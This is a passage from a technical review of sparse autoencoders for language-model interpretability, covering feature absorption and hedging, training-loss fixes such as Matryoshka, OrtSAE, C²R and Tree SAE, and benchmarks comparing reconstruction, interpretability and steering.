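| Cause | The pressure for sparsity | The pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
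| Relation between the features | A hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Includes a negative amount of the child | Includes some of the child, positive or negative |
| Decoder of the parent's latent | Correct | Includes about the same amount of the child as the encoder |
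| Decoder of the child's latent | Includes the parent | No such latent |

The most useful difference between absorption and hedging is how closely the encoder and decoder of the parent's latent align. In the absorbed dictionary from the start of this section, the encoder can point along (1, −1) while the decoder points along (1, 0), a cosine similarity of 0.71. In the earlier hedging example, both pointed along (0.96, 0.29), a similarity of 1. A latent whose encoder and decoder point in different directions is therefore worth checking for absorption, although the two can also differ for other reasons.

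Hedging changes the encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so a high similarity between them can't rule it out. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues report a median similarity of 0.94 in their Pythia dictionary and mistakenly conclude that hedging doesn't explain their results.

### Whether the absorbed dictionary is wrong

One might object that the data fit both dictionaries equally well. In the worked example, the only activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These could come from a parent and a child, or equally from two features that never occur together, one along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). Under the second description, the absorbed dictionary is correct, so it seems we can call it wrong only if we know how the researcher built the data.

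*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, whatever set of inputs a latent fires on is a concept, even if people have no word for it. "Words that begin with S, except 'short'" is therefore a concept, and a latent that fires on exactly those words has a gap only relative to the label a person gave it, such as "words that begin with S".

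The ablation on "short" answers part of the objection. The direction that S words share accounted for almost the whole effect of latent 1085 on how the model spells "short". If the model treated "short" as unrelated to other S words, removing that direction should have made little difference. Chanin and colleagues also evaluated their probes on words outside the training set, so the probe's success can't be explained by memorised words alone. The activation for "short" contains the general feature, and the model uses it, so an S latent that stays inactive on "short" gives a false picture of what the model represents.

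In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without the parent in 5% of the child's appearances. The data then included (0, 1) as well, so the original two features were the simplest description. The dictionary still partly absorbed the parent, whose latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. So training can favour absorption even when the correct features fit the data most simply.

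The objection is harder to dismiss for concepts less clear-cut than spelling. If a latent for "legal text" doesn't activate on patents, a human label isn't evidence that the model treats patents as legal text. The ablation evidence also comes only from prompts where the task is to give the first letter, so it doesn't show that the model uses the S direction when it processes "short" in an ordinary sentence.

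### Using a latent as a detector

Absorption mostly affects recall. When latent 6510 fires, the word probably begins with S, but the latent not firing is weak evidence that the word doesn't. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. This can't reveal the problem because those texts never include the cases the latent misses.

The errors are also systematic. A latent that misses 5% of cases at random will probably still fire somewhere in a long document about its concept, but one that misses a whole type of case won't fire at all on a document containing only cases of that type. The missing types are those with latents of their own, so they may well be common, like New York among American cities.

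Lowering the latent's threshold helps only if the absorption is partial. In the toy model with varying strengths, a reading of 0.22 can still be used to detect the parent. Under full absorption, the parent's latent in the worked example reads 0 both when the child is present and when neither feature is present, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases.

Editing the model through a single latent has a similar problem. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B named by setting the true letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. With the best dictionaries, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but some words changed completely while others didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting latent 6510 to zero has no effect on words where it is already zero. They don't establish how many of the failures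 absorption explains.

Anyone who has labelled examples of a concept can look for missing cases directly:

1. **Collect examples of many different types.** Include the common types, since these are the most likely to have their own latents.
2. **Train a linear probe on some of the examples.** On the rest, list those that the probe classifies correctly but the latent misses.
3. **Look for a pattern in the misses.** If they belong to a few recognisable types, absorption is a likely cause. If they are scattered, the latent may simply be a poor match for the concept.
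4. **Find the latents that fire on the missed examples.** Any whose decoder direction has a positive cosine similarity with the probe may have absorbed the concept. Ablation can then show whether the model uses that part of them.
5. **Combine the latents, or use the probe.** One way to combine them is to multiply each latent's strength by its cosine similarity with the probe and add up the results. For "short", this gives latent 1085 about the same weight as latent 6510 has on other S words.

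For detection alone, the probe is usually the better choice once it exists, since no single latent in the first-letter study matched it. Latents are more attractive when there are no labelled examples, but without labels nobody can check whether a latent misses cases. This is a serious limitation for a concept such as deception, where Chanin and colleagues say users need to know that a latent covers every case. A deception latent can flag texts for a person to read, but the latent's failure to activate shouldn't count as evidence that the model is being honest.

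## Changing the training loss to keep features apart

An absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, so more data or longer training won't fix it. Fixing it requires changing the loss or the structure of the dictionary so that absorption no longer lowers the loss. Researchers have proposed several such changes since early 2025. Nearly all of them target absorption, splitting and composed latents. Few target hedging, which the best-known fix makes worse.

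### Nested prefixes

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to copy the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as several autoencoders of increasing size that train together, each containing the smaller ones. For a dictionary of eight latents with prefixes of 2, 4 and 8, the loss is

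loss = ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₈‖²

where x̂₂ is the copy made from only the first two latents, and so on. With an L1 penalty, each prefix also gets its own penalty term. HierarchicalTopK has a similar loss, but its nested sets contain the strongest latents on each token, whereas a Matryoshka latent keeps the same place on every token.

In the worked example of absorption, the parent feature lies along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1). The parent is present alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in another 5%. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first prefix, the child's latent is third in the order, and λ is 0.1.

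| | Correct dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, first 2 latents | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Average error, first 4 latents | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, all 8 latents | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties for the three prefixes | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| Total | 0.135 | 0.174 |

When both features are present, the first prefix of the correct dictionary reconstructs the parent and misses only the child. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent does not activate on these inputs, so the first prefix reconstructs nothing and its error doubles. This extra error outweighs the benefit of the absorbed dictionary's lower sparsity penalty. An ordinary L1 loss evaluates only the full dictionary, and under that loss the absorbed version wins by 0.027 to 0.030.

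This protection works only if a prefix boundary falls between the parent and child latents. If both are in the first prefix, every prefix can use the child's latent, and the absorbed dictionary again has the lower loss. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed prefixes and prefixes drawn at random for each batch, which would put boundaries between different pairs of latents during training. Under an L1 penalty, weakening the parent slightly also still lowers the loss. If its latent fires at 1 − δ instead of 1, the first prefix's error on that input rises by only δ², while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ.

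According to *Tree SAE*, the Matryoshka dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' toy test learned both parent and child features without absorption. The clearest numbers for a language model come from *C2R*, by a rival group (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100, with five seeds for each design. The absorption rate averaged 0.191 for BatchTopK and 0.036 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka takes more compute because it reconstructs the activation separately for each prefix.

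### The cost in hedging, and reweighting the levels

Each small prefix is in effect a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In the example above, the first prefix has no latent for the child, and tilting the parent's latent 13° towards the child's direction reduces that prefix's error from 0.050 to 0.038. The tilt increases the larger prefixes' error, because a tilted latent reconstructs the parent less accurately when the parent occurs without the child. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a tilt of about 5° minimises the three errors combined. The parent's latent then no longer has gaps, but its direction is slightly wrong.

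The inner levels also contain most of the latents active on a typical token. *Tree SAE* reports a four-level Matryoshka dictionary for GPT-2 small in which the first 1,536 of the 24,576 latents (about 6%) accounted for about 56 of the 80 active on an average token. Any hedging in those latents therefore affects most of what a researcher sees on a given token.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving each level its own weight β:

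loss = β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + β₄‖x − x̂₄‖² + β₈‖x − x̂₈‖²

This is the standard Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the ordinary autoencoder loss when every weight except the outermost is 0. They argue that an intermediate setting can make the two failures cancel out, because hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder while absorption subtracts some.

The running example shows the same trade-off. If the first prefix has a weight of 0.25 and the others stay at 1, the best tilt falls from about 5° to under 2°. Below a weight of about 0.13, leaving a complete gap gives the lower loss again.

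Chanin and colleagues built their own toy model, in which a parent feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of three child features was present in 15% of those inputs. The dictionary had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent. They started training from the correct dictionary. With no weight on the inner level, the parent's latent developed absorption, and when the inner level alone determined that latent, it showed hedging. With an inner-level weight of β = 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the dictionary stayed nearly perfect.

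Equally common children are unrealistic, so they also tried children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. No single weight suited all three. At the best value they found, 0.17, the parent's latent hedged slightly towards the most common child and still had a slight gap for the rarest. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but haven't tested this.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels of 128 to 32,768 latents and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of 0.75 gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32. Across ten seeds per setting, dictionaries with a multiple of about 0.75 did better at k-sparse probing than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries and had less splitting, and absorption stayed low. Two editing tests should both measure whether switching off a few latents removes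 one concept cleanly, but one favoured 0.75 and the other favoured higher values. Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain why.

### Penalties on similar directions

An absorbed child's latent contains the parent's direction, so its own direction moves closer to that of the parent's latent. Another way to discourage absorption is therefore to penalise similarity between decoder directions. In its simplest form, the penalty adds up the squared dot products of all pairs:

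λ × sum of (dᵢ · dⱼ)² over all pairs of latents i and j

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds essentially this term to the training loss of a TopK autoencoder. In the running example, the term is zero for the correct directions because they are at right angles. The absorbed directions, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), have a squared dot product of 0.5.

With 65,536 latents there are about two billion pairs to compare. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces the work by dividing the latents into random chunks and penalising each latent only for its similarity to its closest neighbour in the chunk. It also applies the penalty only at intervals. Together, these measures keep the extra training time below 10%. In Jin and colleagues' five-seed comparison, OrtSAE reduced the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.082 with almost no loss of accuracy. They also found that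 4.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

The penalty discourages distinct latents from pointing in similar directions, even when they should. For example, seven latents for the days of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours. That similarity reflects how the model arranges the days, and the penalty would tend to reduce it. Training against overlap also makes c_dec, the average overlap used earlier to choose L0, much less informative, since a low value may only result from the penalty.

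C²R, Jin and colleagues' own method, combines similarity with how strongly the latents fire. The name is short for cross-sample consistency regularization, and the penalty is

average over all latents i of cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here j is the latent whose direction is most similar to i's, and Zᵢ is the list of latent i's strengths on every input in the batch. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the cosine is negative, the term is zero. For a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies above, the numbers are:

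| | Correct dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength, as L1 counts it | 30 | 27.1 |
| ‖Z‖ for the parent's latent | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| ‖Z‖ for the child's latent | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Sum of the two | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| cos² between the directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| C²R penalty | 0 | 3.8 |

L1 favours the absorbed dictionary, while the sum of the two norms favours the correct one. Jin and colleagues use this reversal for what they call a theoretical guarantee, which applies only once absorption has passed a certain degree. In the notation used earlier, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete), the norms penalise further absorption only if

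δ ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs where it is alone, and B is the same sum for the child. In this example A is 20 and B is 5, so the threshold is one third. Below that threshold, the norms alone would favour a little absorption. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorbed pairs in their trained dictionaries, and 88.1% met the condition.

The similarity factor covers the remaining cases, at least when the true directions are at right angles, because any absorption then makes the penalty positive. It also stops the penalty from merging unrelated latents. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor, their measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

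C²R's absorption rate averaged 0.066 over the five seeds, below OrtSAE's 0.082, but the 95% intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. Both methods also have much lower similarity between neighbouring latents, which Jin and colleagues report as evidence of fewer composed latents. This is weak evidence, because both methods penalise that similarity during training. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

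### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

In a Tree SAE, each child's latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires:

z_child = its usual strength if z_parent > 0, otherwise 0

This rules out the absorbed dictionary's strengths of (0, 1.41) in the running example. The gate alone would still let the parent fire at 0.01 while the child supplied nearly all of the reconstruction. A Matryoshka-style loss discourages that by requiring the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones.

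The difficulty is deciding which latent belongs under which parent. The tree assigns children before anyone knows what the latents will represent, and a child under an inactive parent never fires. Training therefore reassigns dead children at intervals:

1. Add up the reconstruction error on the inputs where each potential parent fires.
2. Give the next child to the parent with the most error per child, counting the new one, and repeat until all the children have a place.
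3. Move dead children to fill the places that this calculation assigns.

For example, if two parents have accumulated errors of 90 and 30, the first would get three of four children and the second would get one. In a four-level test, 8% of the latents in one level were dead without reassignment, and almost none were dead with it. *Tree SAE* still lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation. The number is high partly because the main runs used the standard loss for reviving dead latents only at the top level, which improved reconstruction.

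Those runs used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries had similar absorption, both well below TopK's, and the tree dictionary reconstructed more accurately than Matryoshka or TopK. The tree dictionary also had less absorption than Matryoshka at about 6,000 latents, and about the same at 49,000.

Its clearest advantage was in finding pairs of latents that qualify as parent and child. The parent must fire where the child does, and its direction must be among the five closest to that of a linear probe for the child's concept. But hedging mixes some of the child's direction into the parent latent, which would raise the parent's score on the probe test. The result is therefore better evidence that the latents are related than that they are correct.

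A tree also allows each latent only one parent. The word "short" begins with S and is also an adjective. If the latent for "short" sits under the one for adjectives, the gate does not stop it from absorbing the direction for words that begin with S.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the encoder chooses latents. Its autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the best-matching latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). An ordinary encoder that uses these directions gives the two latents strengths of 1 and 0.92, counting much of the same information twice. Matching pursuit picks the first latent at strength 1, which leaves (0, 0.3), so the second latent gets a strength of only 0.21.

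Costa and colleagues showed that matching pursuit recovers a hierarchy in toy data that BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries couldn't fully reconstruct. On GPT-2 small, however, *Tree SAE* found that matching pursuit reconstructed better than the other three designs but had more absorption and splitting than even plain TopK. Encoding is also slow because latents are chosen one at a time, so a token with 80 active latents takes 80 steps.

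*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses two levels and, like Matryoshka, penalises the top level's error on its own. It also pushes each top-level latent's encoder to be at right angles to the decoder directions of the others, to prevent duplicates such as several latents for "dog". This penalty may remove duplicates, but unlike OrtSAE's, it wouldn't detect absorption. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's encoder can point along (1, −1), which is already at right angles to the child's decoder along (0.71, 0.71), and the child's encoder can also be at right angles to the parent's decoder.

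### Reusing a core of useful latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the Matryoshka loss but carry some latents from one training run to the next. They aim at redundancy and at latents that change between runs, as well as at absorption. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka dictionary.
2. Score the latents in its smallest prefix by how much they matter to the model's next-token prediction. The score on a token is the latent's strength times the slope of the prediction loss along its decoder direction, ignoring the sign. A latent that fires at 2 where the slope is 0.3 scores 0.6. The latent's overall score is the 99th percentile across tokens.
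3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This is the core.
4. Copy only the encoder directions of the core into a new dictionary, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

They ran seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents. The latents chosen in both of the last two cycles formed a final core of 197. They also trained a dictionary with 197 random directions in place of this core. The random latents became almost inactive, while the distilled core remained in use, so the cycles had found directions that are useful for reconstruction.

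New dictionaries built around the core did better than Matryoshka in several tests, particularly absorption, but their latents became much harder to describe at the lowest values of L0. In the main results, the core latents could fire without counting towards the sparsity budget. This alone removes one reason for absorption, so Martin-Linares and Ling trained a version in which the core counted, and they report similar trends.

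Finding the core takes seven extra training runs, although later dictionaries can reuse it without repeating the search. Freezing the core's encoders could also make hedging permanent, because the core comes from the smallest prefix, where hedging should be worst, and hedging affects encoders as much as decoders.

### How the results compare

In the top four rows of this table, the reconstruction score measures how closely the model's predictions match the originals, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than setting the activation to zero. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

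| Design | Model | Width | L0 | Absorption | Reconstruction | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 100 | 0.191 | 0.9621 | None |
| Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.9597 | One more copy per prefix |
| OrtSAE | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 100 | 0.082 | 0.9615 | Under 10% |
| C²R | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 100 | 0.066 | 0.9628 | Slightly more than OrtSAE |
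| Reweighted Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 40 | Still low | – | As for Matryoshka |
| Distilled Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B | About 65,000 | 20–640, plus the core | Better than Matryoshka | – | Seven training runs to find the core |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 32–80 | Similar to Matryoshka | Better than Matryoshka and TopK | Reassigning children |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | Varies by token | Worse than TopK | Better than Tree, Matryoshka and TopK | Latents chosen one at a time |

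The top four rows can be compared directly with one another, but not with the rows below, because Jin and colleagues trained all four on the same data with the same code. However, they tried five penalty weights for C²R, and similar tuning might have improved the other methods. The Tree, Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small are also comparable with one another, since they had the same width, training data and total L0.

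Absorption rates from different models can't be compared. At the same L0 of 100, Jin and colleagues measured a rate of 0.147 for BatchTopK on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B. This difference, a factor of about 20, is larger than the effect of switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka in the five-seed test on Gemma-2-2B, which reduced the rate by a factor of about five.

The case for Matryoshka is the strongest because it also did well in tests run by researchers proposing competing methods. Jin and colleagues describe C²R as consistently the best on absorption in the five-seed test, but Matryoshka's absorption rate in those runs was little more than half of C²R's. Matryoshka's rate was also lower on Llama-3-8B, at 0.035 against 0.041, though higher on Qwen3-8B.

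Elsewhere they concede that Matryoshka has less absorption but object that it reconstructs less accurately. At layer 12 the loss of accuracy is small. At layer 20 of the same model, the two methods had identical reconstruction scores, and Matryoshka again had slightly less absorption.

OrtSAE's numbers here also come from a competitor. For C²R, Tree SAE, reweighting and distillation, the evidence consists of their inventors' own runs.

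### Reducing absorption and hedging together

Reweighted Matryoshka is the only one of these designs that aims to reduce both absorption and hedging, and the evidence for it is uneven. In toy models, balancing the two worked almost perfectly when child features were equally common and fairly well when they were not. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues report absorption and several indirect tests, but not hedging degree, their own measure of hedging. Probing scores improved, as one would expect from less hedging, but the improvement could have other causes.

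OrtSAE and C²R have no narrow inner levels, so they shouldn't add hedging as Matryoshka does. They might reduce the mixing caused by a low L0, since that mixing makes latents overlap. But a penalty on pairs of latents can't detect hedging towards a feature that has no latent. In the earlier example, a single latent pointed along (0.96, 0.29), so there was no other latent to compare it with.

None of the comparisons in the table measured hedging, so it is still unknown whether any repair reduces both failures in a language model. A straightforward test would be to train each design at the same width and L0 and measure its hedging degree.

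Until then, the choice depends on which error does more harm. For detecting a general concept, where missed cases matter most, a Matryoshka dictionary with reduced inner weights is the best-supported option. For steering, where the exact direction matters more, OrtSAE or C²R may be safer, though with somewhat more absorption. All of them still need the probe test for missing cases, because even the best average rate on Gemma-2-2B, 3.6%, can hide a whole type of missed case.

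## Judging reconstruction, interpretability and usefulness separately

Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption in the five-seed comparison but reconstructed slightly worse than the others. More measures won't settle which design is better, because they answer different questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that someone might make for a dictionary:

- It has recovered the model's own features.
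- Its latents have descriptions that correctly predict how they behave.
- Its latents show how the model computes its answers.
- Its latents help with a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests.

A dictionary can do well on one of these measures and fail on another. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on synthetic data with 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonable, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK dictionary with the same width and L0 recovered 99.9% of the features.

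### Scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read through 65,000 latents by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini and a procedure with five steps:

1. Run the dictionary on 2 million tokens of text, cut into passages of 128 tokens.
2. For one latent, collect the passages where it fires most strongly and a sample of others, favouring stronger firings. Highlight the tokens on which it fires.
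3. Ask the language model to write a short description of what the highlighted tokens have in common.
4. Mix 14 unlabelled passages: two with the strongest firings, two from the weighted sample, and ten chosen at random.
5. Give the language model the description and ask which of the 14 make the latent fire. The score is the share of correct answers.

The dictionary's score is the average over 1,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judgements correlated with those of people.

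The score depends heavily on the mix of passages. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so the same judge would score 0.50. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Missed cases rarely affect the score, because they seldom appear among the random passages. Suppose a latent for US cities does not activate on New York, and one passage in 200 mentions New York. Ten random passages would include such a case only about 5% of the time. Weak activations on unrelated text also have little effect, because the procedure favours strong ones.

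The test also doesn't measure a latent's effect on the model's output. A description such as "fires on legal terms" may be accurate even if switching the latent off leaves the output unchanged.

### Eight measures on the same dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. They compared seven designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, and P-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They trained all the dictionaries for a given model on the same data in the same order.

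Four of the eight measures are loss recovered, automated interpretability, k-sparse probing and absorption. The other four change the latents and check what happens:

- **RAVEL** replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has learned to rely on gender. It switches off the latents most related to gender and measures how much the classifier improves.
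- **Targeted probe perturbation** trains a probe for each of several classes, then switches off the latents for one class. Ideally, only that class's probe gets worse.
- **Unlearning** forces latents related to dangerous biology to negative values when they fire. The model should then fail questions on that subject but still answer others.

This table shows the main trends for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

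| Measure | Effect of a higher L0 | Matryoshka at an L0 of 40–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Behind TopK and BatchTopK |
| Automated interpretability | Often worse | Not the best |
| Absorption | Less absorption | Best |
| RAVEL | Better, especially above 400 | Best |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Better, especially above 400 | Best |
| k-sparse probing | Sometimes best at moderate values | Best |
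| Spurious correlation removal | Sometimes best at moderate values | Best |
| Unlearning | No trend listed | Not the best |

This is direct evidence of a trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability. Raising L0 usually makes the reconstruction more accurate and the latents harder to describe. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the measures. The trade-off may depend partly on the training method, since HierarchicalTopK largely avoided it in the test by Balagansky and colleagues.

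Autoencoders with more interpretable latents don't necessarily separate concepts better. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best at an L0 far above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that allowing only a few active latents forces several concepts into a single latent, as when "blue" and "square" are merged into "blue square". But spurious correlation removal, which tests something similar, didn't show the same pattern, so this explanation is incomplete.

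Below an L0 of 100, Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated dictionaries, because its small prefixes must reconstruct activations by themselves. The differences between most designs shrank at L0 values from 100 to 500. Someone who looked only at reconstruction at low L0 would have rejected the design that did best on five other measures. However, Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it did not lead in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M.

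Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability. But most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka generally improved on this task. Feature splitting could explain the decline. A latent for algebra is easier to describe than one for all of mathematics, but removing mathematics from the model then means finding many latents. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues switched off more latents, so it wasn't just a result of switching off a smaller share of the dictionary.

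Some of these measures are too noisy to distinguish similar designs. Scores for k-sparse probing fell within a narrow range, and Gemma-2-2B could answer enough questions in only one of the available unlearning test sets. The tests that need labels also cover only a small fraction of each dictionary's latents. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the results into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

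### Words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, test whether latents distinguish the meanings of a word. They use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they find the latent that activates most strongly on the word. The two sentences should have the same top latent if the meanings match and different ones if they don't.

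On GPT-2 small, ReLU dictionaries had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. This reverses the usual ranking by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Accuracy rose with width but levelled off at about 49,000 latents. Deeper layers had higher reconstruction error, but from around the sixth layer on, their latents distinguished different meanings better.

The ranking of designs is weak evidence against TopK in normal use, because Minegishi and colleagues let 96 to 384 latents fire, up to half the number of dimensions in the model, and most users choose far fewer. The F1 score should also be compared with a baseline. A dictionary in which the same latent always fires most strongly would be right on every pair with matching meanings and wrong on all the others, which would give an F1 of 0.67.

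The test can also misjudge a good dictionary. If the strongest latent represents the word's part of speech, it may stay the same while a weaker latent correctly changes with the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest comparing all the active latents instead.

### Whether interpretable latents steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a latent with a clear description also gives clear control over the model. It used 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820.

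They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score. To measure steering, they added a latent's direction d to the activation:

x′ = x + α m d

Here m is a typical scale for that latent, such as its largest strength, and α sets how strongly to steer. A language model then gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text that expresses the concept perfectly but is gibberish scores 0.

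The dictionaries' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. This is the share of dictionary pairs that are in the same order on both scores, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Much of this association may come from differences in L0. Among dictionaries with an L0 of about 50, the correlation was 0.54, but it fell to 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Each level had only 15 dictionaries, and only the result at 50 was clearly distinguishable from chance. Averaged over the six levels, the correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero.

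Many latents hardly steer the model, so Wang and colleagues looked for the ones that do. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing the latents with the largest changes improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. It seems better to select latents for steering by their effect on the output than by how well someone can describe them.

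Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, offer a reason for the gap. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how Gemma-2-2B's scores for possible next tokens changed. Removing a latent that always made the same tokens less likely would change the scores along a single direction. Such latents were rare in all three designs they tested.

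Latents involved in copying from the prompt had especially scattered effects. Removing a latent that helps the model repeat an earlier word makes "enlarged" less likely in one prompt and a different word less likely in another. The latent has the same function in both prompts but doesn't give a reusable direction for steering. Latents related to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually still spread over several directions.

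### Keeping the part that the dictionary misses

An edit made through a dictionary can also change the model for reasons unrelated to the latent. Write e for the remainder, the part of the activation that the copy leaves out:

e = x − x̂

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can be large. If the dictionary explains 85% of the variance, the remainder has the other 15%, so its typical length is about 39% of the activation's typical distance from the mean. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction removes this whole remainder along with the latent.

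In the first worked example, the latent for A alone reconstructed the activation (2, 0.3) as (2, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 0.3). Suppose a researcher switches A off to see what it does.

| Method | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the edited copy | (2, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (−2, −0.3) |
| Edit the copy and add the remainder back | (2, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | (−2, 0) |
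| Compare the edited copy with the unedited copy | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Only the top row mixes the effect of A with the loss of the remainder. The method in the middle row amounts to adding the latent's change directly to the original activation. If z′ is the edited list of strengths and D the matrix of directions, then

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Hoang and colleagues use the method in the bottom row. It also isolates the latent's contribution, but in both runs the rest of the network receives an imperfect copy of the activation, and the network might respond differently if the same change were made to the original. Adding the remainder back is therefore better when the question is about the unmodified model.

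The remainder can still contain part of the concept being edited. Karvonen and colleagues usually add it back, but not in RAVEL, where doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the remainder for "Paris" still contains information about Paris, which counteracts an edit meant to put the city in Japan. If switching off every latent for a concept doesn't remove it from the model's behaviour, the dictionary may have missed part of the concept. Some studies of circuits, which trace how latents affect one another, treat the remainder as a separate component so they can check how much of an effect passes through it.

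Even an edit that isolates one latent can give a misleading result. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from earlier research. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a negative value would make later layers switch the answer to English. The activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) is then 0.71 for French prompts and −0.71 for English ones. Changing that component to −0.71 on a French prompt moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model answers in English.

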